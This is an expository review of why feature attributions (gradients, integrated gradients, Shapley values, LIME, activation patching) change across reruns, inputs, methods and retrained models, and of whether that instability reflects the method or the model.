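# Unstable Feature Attributions: Evidence about the Model or about the Method

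## What attributions measure and the ways they can change

Feature attribution explains one output of a machine-learning model by dividing the credit for it among the parts of the input. When a classifier labels a chest X-ray as pneumonia, an attribution method gives every pixel a score. When a language model completes a sentence, the method scores the sentence's words. Researchers also apply the idea to a network's internal components, scoring each by its effect on the output. Developers, doctors and auditors use these scores to judge whether a model relies on sensible evidence. But the scores often change when the input, the data, the method or the training run changes slightly, even when the model's prediction stays the same.

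The model is a function f that turns n features into one number, such as the probability of a class. For an input x = (x₁, …, xₙ), an attribution is a list of n scores, a₁ to aₙ, where aᵢ is the contribution of xᵢ to f(x). In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) define an attribution relative to a second input, the baseline x′, which stands for the absence of the features. They do so because people who blame a cause compare what happened with what would have happened without that cause.

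"Contribution" can mean several things, and each method uses one of these meanings. In statistics, the exact quantity a method is meant to measure is called its estimand. The number the software returns may differ from the estimand because of sampling or approximation, and this difference is called estimator error.

### Five methods and their estimands

The **input gradient** is the slope of the output with respect to each feature:

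$$a_i = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x)$$

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied gradients to image classifiers. Near a given image, the network behaves roughly like a linear model whose weights are the slopes of the class score with respect to each pixel. A small change to a pixel with a large slope moves the score a lot. The estimand is the slope at exactly x, which standard software computes with practically no error. However, a slope can miss what produced the output. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x accounts for the whole output.

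**Integrated gradients**, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed instead, adds up the slopes along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Integrated gradients satisfies a property called completeness: its scores sum to f(x) − f(x′), where x′ is the baseline. On the function that climbs and then flattens, x therefore gets a score of 1, the full change in output. The quantity being estimated depends on the baseline, which for images is often a black image, and on the use of a straight path. Software approximates the integral with a sum over about 20 to 300 points, which introduces a small estimation error.

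**Shapley values** come from game theory. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, explain them with a company whose profit v(S) depends on the set S of employees who turn up for work. Each employee i receives a weighted average of the profit that i adds to every group of colleagues:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

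Here D is the full set of n employees. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the attribution framework SHAP on this rule, with features as the employees and the model's output as the profit. Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so a value has to be filled in. Chen and colleagues describe three common choices: a fixed baseline value, values drawn from the data at large (marginal Shapley values), and values drawn from the data given the features that are present (conditional Shapley values). These are three estimands under one name, and Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, report that the variants give very different results. The coding of a variable can also change its attribution. In a linear model that Chen and colleagues work through with an all-zeros baseline, a man's gender scores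 0 if the data code male as 0 and −10 if they code male as 1, although the model and the man are the same. Estimation is a separate problem because the number of groups S doubles with every added feature, so general-purpose software samples them.

**LIME** (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) fits a simple model around one prediction. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, cut an image into patches, or a text into words, and switch random selections of them off. They run the classifier on every altered copy z and fit a linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The coefficients are the attribution. Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, write the target as

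$$w = \arg\min_v\; \mathbb{E}_{z'}\big[\pi(z')\,(f(z) - v^\top z')^2\big] + \lambda\lVert v\rVert^2$$

where z′ is a string of ones and zeros recording which patches are on, π is the weighting and λ penalises large coefficients. That w is the estimand, and the software approximates it from a finite sample of strings. For data in tables, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) derives an explicit vector that the coefficients come close to when the sample is large and the fit is ordinary least squares. LIME therefore has a definite target, however much its output may wobble around it.

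**Activation patching** scores the components inside a network. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, set it out with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its internal activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while overwriting one component's activation with the saved one. The score is the shift in the output, here from "Rome" towards "Paris", and the procedure repeats for every component of interest. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, express the score of a component e as

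$$S(e, x, x_{\text{corr}}) = Y\big(x, M_e(x_{\text{corr}})\big) - Y\big(x, M_e(x)\big)$$

M_e is the activation of e, and x_corr is the altered prompt. Y is the output measure, often the score of the right answer minus the score of a rival answer. The estimand is the effect of one swap for one pair of prompts, which software can compute exactly. If the swapped-in activations come from an Italian translation of the Colosseum prompt, the experiment locates the handling of language instead of landmarks. Putting corrupted activations into a clean run (noising) tests whether a component is necessary for the behaviour, while putting clean activations into a corrupted run (denoising) tests whether it is sufficient. Researchers looking for a circuit, a small set of components said to produce a behaviour, usually average the scores over many prompts. Their estimand is then the average over all prompts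 of that kind, which they estimate from a finite set.

### One small function

Take f(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁, x₂), which returns the larger of two numbers, at the inputs (1.01, 1.00) and (1.00, 1.01). The output is 1.01 both times. With (0, 0) as the baseline, and as the corrupted run for patching, the scores are these:

| Method | Scores at (1.01, 1.00) | Scores at (1.00, 1.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
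| Integrated gradients | (1.01, 0) | (0, 1.01) |
| Shapley values | (0.51, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.51) |
| Patching, noising | (−0.01, 0) | (0, −0.01) |
| Patching, denoising | (1.01, 1.00) | (1.00, 1.01) |

The Shapley values average each input's contribution over the two orders in which the inputs can be added. If x₁ is added first, it raises the output from 0 to 1.01; if it is added after x₂, it raises the output by only 0.01, so its average is 0.51. For x₂ the two contributions are 1.00 and 0, which average 0.50. LIME gives the same numbers when fitted with an intercept, equal weights and no penalty to all four on-off combinations. Using a baseline does not guarantee stable attributions. Integrated gradients uses the baseline (0, 0) but still flips along with the plain gradient, because x₁ is the larger input all the way along the line from (0, 0) to (1.01, 1.00).

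Every score in the table is correct, because each method computes its own estimand exactly, without sampling or approximation. The gradient measures the effect of a tiny change in x₁, which moves the output at (1.01, 1.00) but not at (1.00, 1.01). The Shapley values reflect the fact that either number could almost replace the other. The two patching directions give different results for the same reason. Removing one number hardly changes the output while the other remains, but restoring either one alone brings back nearly the whole output. Heimersheim and Nanda describe this pattern in circuits where either of two components is enough.

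The function also has a Lipschitz constant of only 1, meaning that its output never changes by more than its input does. Image networks contain many units of this kind in "max-pooling" layers, which pass on the largest value in a small neighbourhood. Simonyan and colleagues show that the gradient through such a layer goes entirely to the largest entry.

### Five kinds of change

In the example, only the input changed. Studies of stability vary different things, so the term "stability" means little unless we say what is being varied.

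*Rerunning the same analysis* keeps the model, the input, the data and the method's settings fixed. Only the random draws inside the procedure differ. An input gradient is the same every time, whereas Tan and colleagues show LIME explanations from two random seeds that largely disagree. Both runs have the same model and estimand, so the difference must be estimator error. Changing the seed can also change the data, however. In *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), a study of circuits in one language model, the seed determines which prompts enter the analysis.

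With *a nearby input*, x changes slightly while the model and the method stay fixed. Researchers commonly also require the predicted class to stay the same. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) separates the sensitivity of the model's output from the sensitivity of the explanation, since either can be large while the other is small.

*Another method* means a different estimand for the same model and input. *Input-Dependent Fisher Information for Local Sensitivity Analysis of Medical Image Classifiers* (2026) shows heat maps from five related methods for one trained network and one chest X-ray of an enlarged heart. The maps differ in which areas they highlight and how far the highlighting spreads. Changing the baseline, the weighting in LIME or the direction of patching also counts as another method, even if the software's name stays the same. Drawing more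 samples does not count, because the estimand stays the same.

*A retrained model* has the same architecture, training data and recipe as the original, but new random choices in training give it different weights. The input and the attribution method stay fixed. In *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*, Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues fine-tuned a speech model nine times from one starting point and compared the attributions across all 36 pairs. They assumed that runs with nearly perfect accuracy and matching predictions rely on comparable features. Under that assumption, disagreement between the attributions counts against the method, but without it, the disagreement could mean that the nine networks work differently. A looser version compares one network before and after further training. Elangovan and Ting (2026) do this with fine-tuned X-ray classifiers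 in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*.

The last kind of change is *a new dataset*, where the model and the method stay fixed but the examples under analysis change. This matters most for attributions that average over many inputs. Méloux and colleagues draw 100 random resamples from one set of prompts (the bootstrap), and also try newly generated prompts and paraphrases. The new data can also differ much more, as when images come from another hospital. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) recommends checking that maps are consistent across sites, since their fine detail may reflect the scanner or the stain instead of the tissue. If a team also retrains the model on the new data, it cannot tell from the attributions alone whether the new examples or the retraining mattered.

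### Measuring the change

For nearby inputs, a direct measure of instability is the distance between the two attributions divided by the distance between the two inputs, taking the largest ratio in a small neighbourhood. This is a local Lipschitz constant for the attribution. Between the two points of the example, the ratio is 100 for the gradient and 1 for the Shapley values. If the two numbers are closer, at 1.001 and 1.000, the gradient's ratio rises to 1,000 while the Shapley ratio stays at 1. *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) also compares the change in the attribution with the change in the model's internal representations or output, so that a large change in the attribution counts as less unstable when the model's behaviour has also changed a lot.

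Other measures compare two attributions without reference to how far the input moved:

- **Top-k overlap** is the share of the k highest-scoring features that two attributions have in common. Shen and colleagues use the top 20% of features, where two random selections would share about a fifth.
- **Rank correlation** (Spearman's or Kendall's) compares the order of all the features. It is 1 for the same order, around 0 for unrelated orders and −1 for a full reversal.
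- **Intersection over union** (IoU) compares highlighted regions. Elangovan and Ting scale each map to run from 0 to 1, keep the pixels above 0.2, and divide the area that two maps share by the area that they cover together.
- The **Jaccard index** is the same fraction for sets of any kind, such as the connections in two circuits: |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.
- The **coefficient of variation**, σ/|μ|, is the standard deviation of a score across repetitions or inputs, divided by the size of its mean. At 1, the spread is as large as the score.

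The choice of measure can determine whether attributions are judged stable. In the max example, the top feature changes and the order reverses for both the gradient and the Shapley values, so both methods get a top-1 overlap of 0 and a rank correlation of −1. Yet the Shapley values moved by only a hundredth, while the gradient swung from one extreme to the other. An IoU with a cutoff of 0.2 on the raw scores reflects this difference, at 0 for the gradient and 1 for the Shapley values. Figures from different studies also need converting to a common measure before they can be compared. For example, two equally large sets that share 60% of their members have a Jaccard index of only 0.43. The coefficient of variation becomes very large when the mean is close to zero, so a component with no effect on average can appear highly unstable.

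### Reliability and validity

None of these measures shows whether an attribution is right. Shen and colleagues borrow the distinction between reliability and validity from psychological testing. Reliability is getting the same answer when the measurement is repeated under similar conditions. Validity is measuring what one set out to measure, which for attributions is largely the same as faithfulness, the match between the scores and what the model relies on. A method that gave every feature the same score on every input would be perfectly reliable, but its scores wouldn't show which features the model relies on.

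Shen and colleagues want to establish reliability before validity. That order is hard to fault for reruns, since a number that depends on the seed cannot be trusted as a measurement. It is less convincing for nearby inputs. Agarwal and colleagues argue that an explanation should vary between two points where the model behaves differently, as the gradient of the max function does. Demanding stability there would mean accepting a wrong slope or choosing a different quantity to estimate.

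When an attribution changes but the prediction does not, the method may be at fault, or the model may have come to rely on something else. Stability may also be a property of the model and method combined, or the evidence may be unable to single out one attribution at all. Sundararajan and colleagues wrote in 2017 that no empirical evaluation they could think of separated a misbehaving model from a misbehaving method or from the side effects of altering the data. The cause matters in debugging. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to find that a classifier with 94% accuracy was distinguishing atheist from Christian newsgroup posts by words such as "Posting" and "Host", and an engineer who acts on such an explanation needs to know that another run would not have produced different words. In medicine, Elangovan and Ting describe a network that still diagnoses COVID-19 pneumonia correctly after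 fine-tuning while its heat map moves to other parts of the lungs. A doctor could lose faith in a sound model as a result, or keep trusting one that has come to rely on the wrong features. Safety auditors face the same doubt about a model's internal mechanisms, and Méloux and colleagues warn that a single unstable result can give unjustified confidence that a model is safe.

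## The case that the method is at fault

Many researchers treat an unstable attribution as a defect in the method that produced it. Their argument has three premises:

1. The model's output hardly changed.
2. When a model's output hardly changes, a faithful account of how the model reached it should hardly change either.
3. The attribution changed a lot.

It follows that at least one of the two attributions misdescribes the model, and the blame falls on the method that produced them both.

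The first and third premises are matters of measurement, but most of the dispute is about the second, which is a claim about how models work. Hancox-Li (2020), in *Robustness in Machine Learning Explanations*, defends it for methods such as LIME, which are only meant to approximate the model's behaviour close to one input. We normally expect a model to process neighbouring inputs in similar ways, especially if they lead to the same output, so an approximation that differs sharply between neighbours has missed the model's local behaviour. Examining the model's inner workings won't show which of the two explanations is better, because these methods don't describe those workings. In practice, Hancox-Li adds, all data contain some measurement error, so if the explanation changes within that margin, nobody knows which explanation belongs to the real case.

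### Rerunning the same analysis

When the model, the input and the estimand stay the same, any difference between two runs is estimator error, so the second premise needs no defence. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020) accordingly counts LIME as stable when repeated calls under the same conditions give statistically equal explanations.

LIME often fails this test. In *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) call it unstable by design because each run draws new altered copies of the input, so a feature's coefficient can change in size or sign. In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) measured the effect on a random forest of 500 trees trained on breast cancer data. They ran LIME 100 times on one test case. Each run drew 1,000 synthetic points around the case and kept the five features that seemed to matter most. Only three features made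 the list consistently, and the order of the top three varied between runs.

Part of the trouble is the way LIME selects features. It often uses LASSO, a form of regression that brings in features one at a time, each time taking the one most correlated with whatever remains unexplained. A tiny difference between two correlations can decide which feature enters first, and the later choices build on that one. Zhou and colleagues turn this observation into a test. Suppose the two leading candidates have estimated correlations ĉ₁ and ĉ₂, based on n synthetic points. A repeat run will very probably pick the same one if

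$$\hat c_1 - \hat c_2 > Z_\alpha \sqrt{\frac{2s^2}{n}}$$

Here s² is the variance, across synthetic points, of the difference between the two candidates. Z_α is the normal distribution's cutoff for an error rate α (1.645 for 5%). The factor of 2 allows for noise in both runs. If the gap is too small, the number of points must rise to n′ = n(Z_α/Z_p)², where Z_p is the gap measured in standard errors. A gap of one standard error at n = 1,000 therefore requires about 2,700 points. S-LIME draws the larger sample and starts again. If two features matter equally, no sample is large enough, so Zhou and colleagues allow a cap on the number of points.

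Sampled Shapley values have the same problem. *Shapley Values* (2025) compares sampled estimates with exact values in a case with four features, where all 14 groups can be evaluated, and tracks the error and the spread as the sample grows. It also covers the case where the features' contributions simply add up. The sampled estimate is then exact as soon as the sampled groups are varied enough to determine every contribution. The random draws matter more when the features interact, so the amount of noise depends partly on the model.

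*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a loan applicant whom a classifier rejects with high confidence. One run of SHAP lists the top three factors as the credit amount, existing credit lines and the length of the loan. A second run, on the same classifier and applicant, lists three different ones: savings, checking account status and credit history.

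Whether that example shows estimator error depends on what SHAP is meant to estimate. SHAP fills in missing features from a set of background rows, and each run drew a new set of 100. As Hwang and colleagues point out, the background is part of the estimand. If the target is the Shapley value relative to all the training data, the runs are two noisy estimates of the same number, and the remedy is to use more rows. If it is the value relative to the 100 rows drawn, the runs have different targets and both may be right, so the remedy is to choose the background deliberately. Either way, the difference comes from the method, because the model never changed. Hwang and colleagues also tried condensing the training data into a few cluster centres. The runs then agreed more closely, but the explanations could differ greatly from those based on the full data.

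Larger background samples reduce the noise. In *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), 47 of 435 feature pairs were unstable when SHAP was rerun with 50 background rows, and 18 were unstable with 200 rows. Across 20 separately trained networks, 380 pairs were unstable, so sampling noise was by far the smaller problem. Hwang and colleagues found that which source causes more disagreement depends on the data. Retraining generally caused more on their small datasets, of under 1,000 rows, while rerunning SHAP caused more on the datasets of about 45,000 rows.

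### Small gaps between scores

Users often read an attribution as a ranking, and the same amount of noise changes a ranking more often when the true scores are close together. Suppose two features have true scores of 0.51 and 0.50, and each run estimates both with a standard deviation of 0.02. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the estimated difference has a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.02 × √2, or about 0.028. The estimated difference is therefore negative in about 36% of runs, which puts the two features in the wrong order. Any two runs give different orders about 46% of the time. With true scores of 0.60 and 0.40 and the same noise, the order would be wrong in about one in a trillion runs.

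Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, build a measure of stability on this relation. They run a method many times on one input and estimate the distribution of each feature's score. The separation between two features is then 1 minus the area that their distributions share, divided by the area that they cover together. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ and means that differ by Δ, it works out as

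$$d = \frac{2\Phi(z) - 1}{\Phi(z)}, \qquad z = \frac{\Delta}{2\sigma}$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The separation is 0 when the distributions coincide and approaches 1 as they move apart. For scores of 0.51 and 0.50, z is 0.25 and d is about 0.33. For 0.60 and 0.40, z is 5 and d is practically 1.

An attribution is "k-stable" if k is the largest number of top-ranked features that are all separated from one another by at least a set threshold, which Conti and colleagues put at 0.9. When the features are equally noisy, meeting this threshold requires a gap of about 2.7 standard deviations, and two features that far apart still swap ranks in about 3% of runs. Separating 0.51 from 0.50 this well would require cutting the standard deviation from 0.02 to below 0.004. If the error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, as it usually does,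 this requires nearly 30 times as many samples.

Conti and colleagues applied the measure to four tabular datasets, with 50 test cases from each and 50 runs per case. On two of the datasets, SHAP returned practically the same scores every time. On the heart disease data, with a random forest, SHAP's stable ranking was at least as long as LIME's in 74% of cases, and LIME's was at least as long as SHAP's in 36% (ties count in both figures). A more informative experiment used synthetic data with known feature weights. When Conti and colleagues narrowed the range of the weights from 0.4–1 to 0.8–1, LIME's stable rankings became shorter, although LIME itself had not changed. A short stable ranking can therefore come from near-ties in the model as well as from a noisy method.

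They also acknowledge the measure's limits. A faithful and unbiased method gets a low value when the true scores are close together. A method whose scores settle on arbitrary but distinct numbers gets the highest possible value, even though it describes nothing in the model. A swap between two nearly equal features proves that the method is noisy, but the noise may be too small to matter for any other purpose.

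### Nudging the input

When the input changes as well, the argument depends on the second premise. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) state this premise explicitly in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, where they write that similar inputs should give rise to similar explanations. They reason that an explanation meant to hold around a point should stay roughly constant there. They tested this by estimating the attribution's local Lipschitz constant, searching near each input for the neighbour with the largest ratio of change in attribution to change in input.

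On a classifier of handwritten digits, small perturbations affected every method they tried, and LIME most of all. Adding slight random noise to a digit barely moved the predicted probability but changed some of the heat maps a lot. They also took a photograph of a dog, which a larger network labelled "bull mastiff", and searched for a small change to it that would alter the explanation most. The network gave that label a probability of 0.7308 before the change and 0.7307 after it. Most people could not have told the two pictures apart, but their gradient maps looked very different.

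However, these results don't separate the method's effect from the model's. On a simple two-dimensional dataset, LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations of a linear classifier and unstable ones of a small neural network, so the instability depended on the model too. The ratio can also be misleading for any method that samples. The noise between runs doesn't shrink as two inputs move closer together, so unless the researcher fixes the random seed, the ratio can become enormous even if the nudge has no effect. Rerunning the method on the unchanged input would show how much of the difference is noise.

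In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) tested three attribution methods that involve no random draws: input gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input. They used 512 ImageNet photographs that a network classified correctly. As a baseline, they randomly moved every pixel up or down by 8 steps on the usual 255-step brightness scale. For all three methods, the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels before and after the change overlapped by less than 30% on average.

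Deliberate attacks changed the maps more than random changes did. Ghorbani and colleagues adjusted the pixels step by step to change the map as much as possible, and kept only altered images that got the same label. One attack lowered the scores of the pixels that had ranked highest, and another moved the centre of the map. A third shifted the map towards a chosen area, so that the map for a correctly labelled truck highlighted a cloud above it. Of the three attribution methods, integrated gradients was the hardest to attack. Under random changes, the overall shape of the maps stayed much the same while local details moved, so the overlap figure overstates the effect. Only the results for random changes bear on ordinary use. The attacks prove that a similar image with a misleading map exists, which matters if somebody wants to deceive an auditor, but they don't show how often such images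 occur by chance.

### A shift that the network cancels out

A sceptic can always reply that the model may have treated the two inputs differently. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, designed an experiment that rules this out. They trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, and it reached 98.3% accuracy. Then they subtracted 1 from every pixel, so that the values ran from −1 to 0, and built a second network to match. They did not retrain anything. Each neuron in the first layer computes wᵀx + b, where w holds its weights and b is a constant called the bias. If m is the shift added to the input, changing the bias to

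$$b_2 = b_1 - w^{\top} m$$

cancels the shift exactly. The two networks have the same weights, and every activation from the first layer onwards is the same for matching images. So are the outputs and the gradients.

Methods that multiply the gradient by the input still gave different maps. A one-neuron example shows why. If f(x) = 3x and x = 0.2, the output is 0.6, the gradient is 3, and gradient times input gives a score of 0.6. After the shift, the same pixel has the value −0.8 and the matching function is 3x + 3. The output is still 0.6 and the gradient is still 3, but the score is now −2.4.

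Integrated gradients passed or failed depending on the baseline. With a baseline of zero, the second network's score in the small example is again −2.4. With a black image as the baseline, which means 0 in the first coding and −1 in the second, the score is 0.6 for both networks. The zero baseline failed because a pixel value of 0 is black in the first coding and white in the second. Kindermans and colleagues then made the black baseline fail too, by using a chequered pattern as the shift instead of a single number. They also designed a shift that made a hand-drawn cat appear in the explanation of a digit. None of these shifts affected plain gradients or PatternAttribution, a method that derives its reference point from the way the data vary.

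This experiment is better evidence against a method than the nudged photographs, because the whole computation stays the same, not just the final output. But it counts only against fixed baseline rules, such as "use zeros" or "use the darkest value", and against multiplying by raw pixel values whose zero point is arbitrary. If the analyst shifts the baseline by the same pattern as the data, the difference between input and baseline does not change, and integrated gradients gives identical maps for the two networks.

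### Ten methods on the same medical images

Another way to look for how much of the instability comes from the method is to compare many methods on the same models and images. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026) applied eight methods to four convolutional networks and two other methods to four vision transformers, a newer type of image network. They used three sets of images: skin lesions, retinal scans and chest X-rays.

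For the attack, they altered 100 images per method to lower the scores of the pixels that had ranked highest. No pixel could change by more than 2/255 of its range, and the predicted class had to stay the same. They also tested ordinary damage from lower contrast, JPEG compression and speckle noise. They measured how similar the maps were using a standard index of structural similarity and their own agreement score, which first blurs each map slightly so that highlighting a neighbouring pixel counts as nearly the same. Both scores run from 0 to 1, where 1 means identical.

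The table gives results for five of the methods applied to one network, ResNet-50, on the skin lesion images. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the input. Grad-CAM++ builds a coarse map from the last convolutional layer.

| Method | Similarity after attack | Agreement after attack | Similarity at lower contrast | Agreement at lower contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
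| Grad-CAM++ | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Input gradient | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.82 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.28 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.74 |

Every row uses the same network, so the network alone cannot explain why the rows differ. The gap was even wider for one of the transformers on chest X-rays. After the attack, the similarity was 0.92 for AttnLRP, which passes relevance backwards through the layers by fixed rules, and 0.27 for LibraGrad, which changes how gradients flow backwards.

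However, the ranking of methods depends on the damage, the measure and the network. SmoothGrad did best under attack, and Grad-CAM++ did best at lower contrast. The input gradient ranked near the bottom on similarity but second on agreement after the attack. DeepLIFT's maps stayed more similar than those of integrated gradients, although Ghorbani and colleagues had found integrated gradients the hardest to attack. On a different network, VGG16, SmoothGrad's similarity after the attack rose to 0.84, while that of Grad-CAM++ fell to 0.42.

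The first premise also needs checking before anyone uses these figures in the argument. ResNet-50's accuracy on skin lesions was 91% on the original images and 90% at lower contrast, but it fell to 77% with JPEG compression and 73% with speckle noise. The model's answer must have changed on many of the compressed or noisy images, and a faithful map could be expected to change with it.

The comparison shows that the choice of method affects stability, but not that the less stable methods describe the network less well, because neither measure compares the attributions with what the network relies on. SmoothGrad averages gradients over a neighbourhood, so it is likely to change less than the plain gradient whether or not that average is what the user wants to know.

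### Equal outputs without equal reliance

The second premise is false as a general rule. The earlier example, max(x₁, x₂), has the same output at (1.01, 1.00) and (1.00, 1.01), but lowering x₁ by 0.005 changes the output only at the first input, and lowering x₂ by 0.005 changes it only at the second. This test doesn't use an attribution method. A model can therefore rely on different features at two inputs even when its outputs are identical.

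Ghorbani and colleagues also conclude from their own results that the maps are vulnerable but the methods are not broken, because the gradient correctly measures the network's sensitivity at each of the two images. They attribute the difference between the maps to the network's sharply curved decision boundary. Their experiment is therefore weak evidence against the methods, although it is a natural one to cite.

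We can repair the premise by requiring the model's whole computation, not just its output, to stay nearly the same. A faithful account of that computation should then hardly change either. The two networks of Kindermans and colleagues meet this condition. The bull mastiff example may not, because the outputs 0.7308 and 0.7307 come from only the last step of a long calculation, and the earlier steps could have changed a good deal. The repaired argument is much harder to apply, because the researcher has to examine the model's internal computation before blaming the method.

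Someone who blames the method could also accept that the gradient is correct and still object to its use. A doctor who wants to know which part of an X-ray supports a diagnosis has little use for a slope that holds only for changes to the image too small to see. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think an explanation used for debugging should probably include every influence on the output, even erratic ones. When the goal is to understand the thing being modeled, they want explanations at least as robust as the model, and perhaps more so. Hancox-Li agrees that robustness matters when we want to learn about real patterns in the world, and may not when we only want to debug the current model. In such cases the fault is in the choice of what to estimate, and more sampling would not correct it.

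In *Why do explanations fail?*, Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024) classify failures as arising either in the system or in the user's interpretation. System failures include misleading explanations, where the model predicts wrongly or the explainer is unfaithful, and contradictory ones. Contradictory explanations include competing explanations, where parts of a single explanation conflict, incompatible explanations, where different methods disagree, and unstable explanations. Bove and colleagues assume that all contradictory explanations are faithful to an accurate model, so in their scheme instability alone is not a sign of unfaithfulness. Instability can come from random sampling in the explainer, from abrupt changes in the model's behaviour, or from a user who sees two cases as alike that the model treats differently.

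In their view, whether instability counts as a failure depends on what users need, what they know about the method and how similar they expect the explanations to be. Someone who knows that very local explanations vary more from point to point may not be troubled by the variation. This argument is persuasive for nudged inputs, where the expectation of similarity may be mistaken, but less so for reruns, where the error exists whatever users expect. Even for reruns, the harm depends on how the explanation is used. A developer who sees scores of 0.51 and 0.50 with their margins of error will treat them as a tie and lose nothing if their order changes, but a loan applicant whose refusal letter gives only the top reason could get different advice depending on the random seed.

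## The case that the model itself is unstable

An attribution can also change because the model's behaviour does. For example, the gradient of max(x₁, x₂) changes abruptly when x₂ overtakes x₁. On this view, an unstable attribution correctly describes a function that changes sharply. Any fault lies in the model, and switching to a steadier attribution method would only hide it.

Several theorems support this view by limiting how much an attribution can change between two nearby inputs when the model is smooth. A change larger than the limit therefore means that the model is not smooth. For Shapley values, though, real attributions seldom change enough to exceed the limit, so this reasoning seldom settles whether the model or the method is at fault.

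### A limit for Shapley values

Khan, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, derive such a limit from the model's Lipschitz constant. Let f be a model with d features and Lipschitz constant L, so that its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. Let x and x′ be two inputs a distance r apart. Distance here means the p-norm, (Σ|xᵢ − x′ᵢ|^p)^(1/p), which is ordinary straight-line distance when p = 2. Write x_S for a masked copy of x, which keeps the features in the set S and has the baseline value, here zero, everywhere else. The exact Shapley value φᵢ(x) is a weighted average of how much the output rises when feature i joins each set S of other features, with weights C_S that add up to 1. Subtracting the value for x′ and pairing the terms in which the same features are present gives

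$$\phi_i(x) - \phi_i(x') = \sum_{S \not\ni i} C_S\,\Big\{\big[f(x_{S\cup\{i\}}) - f(x'_{S\cup\{i\}})\big] - \big[f(x_S) - f(x'_S)\big]\Big\}$$

Each square bracket compares masked copies of the two inputs with the same features missing. Putting the same baseline values into both can remove differences between them but never adds any, so the copies are at most r apart. Each bracket therefore lies between −Lr and Lr, and the difference between two brackets is at most 2Lr in size. A weighted average of such differences can't exceed 2Lr either, so no single score moves by more than that. In the worst case, all d scores move by the full amount, and the distance between the attributions is (d·(2Lr)^p)^(1/p). Hence

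$$\lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x') \rVert_p \;\le\; 2\,d^{1/p}\,L\,r$$

In the max example, d = 2, L = 1 and the inputs are about 0.014 apart, so the bound for p = 2 is 0.04. The Shapley values moved by 0.014, well within the bound, but their order still reversed, because a limit on how far the values move doesn't keep their ranking fixed. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2022) points out that most defences limit distances, while evaluations usually look at which features rank highest.

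Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, derive the same factor for p = 2 in a different way. They treat an attribution as a weighted combination of the model's outputs on all the masked inputs. If the weights keep each score between the feature's smallest and largest actual contribution, the factor is 2√d for every method. Developers can't lower it by choosing another weighting of this kind, so Lin and colleagues conclude that attribution robustness "in some sense reduces to model robustness".

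Assuming that one constant holds over the whole input space is a strong assumption for a neural network, so Khan and colleagues also prove a version for models that are smooth most of the time. If the limit on the output holds for a share 1 − α of nearby pairs of inputs, then the limit on the Shapley values holds for a share of at least 1 − β. β is at least as large as α because the model may be less smooth at masked inputs than at real ones.

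### What a larger jump would prove

The bound can also be used to test the model. If the exact Shapley values of two inputs differ by more than 2·d^(1/p)·L·r, the model is less smooth than L implies. Suppose a credit model has four features, we believe L is 1, and two applicants are 0.1 apart. The bound for p = 2 is 2 × 2 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.4. If their exact Shapley values are 0.6 apart, the true L must be at least 1.5, and better attribution software would not remove the jump. However, the sharp change may occur only at masked inputs, so the model could still be smooth on real applicants.

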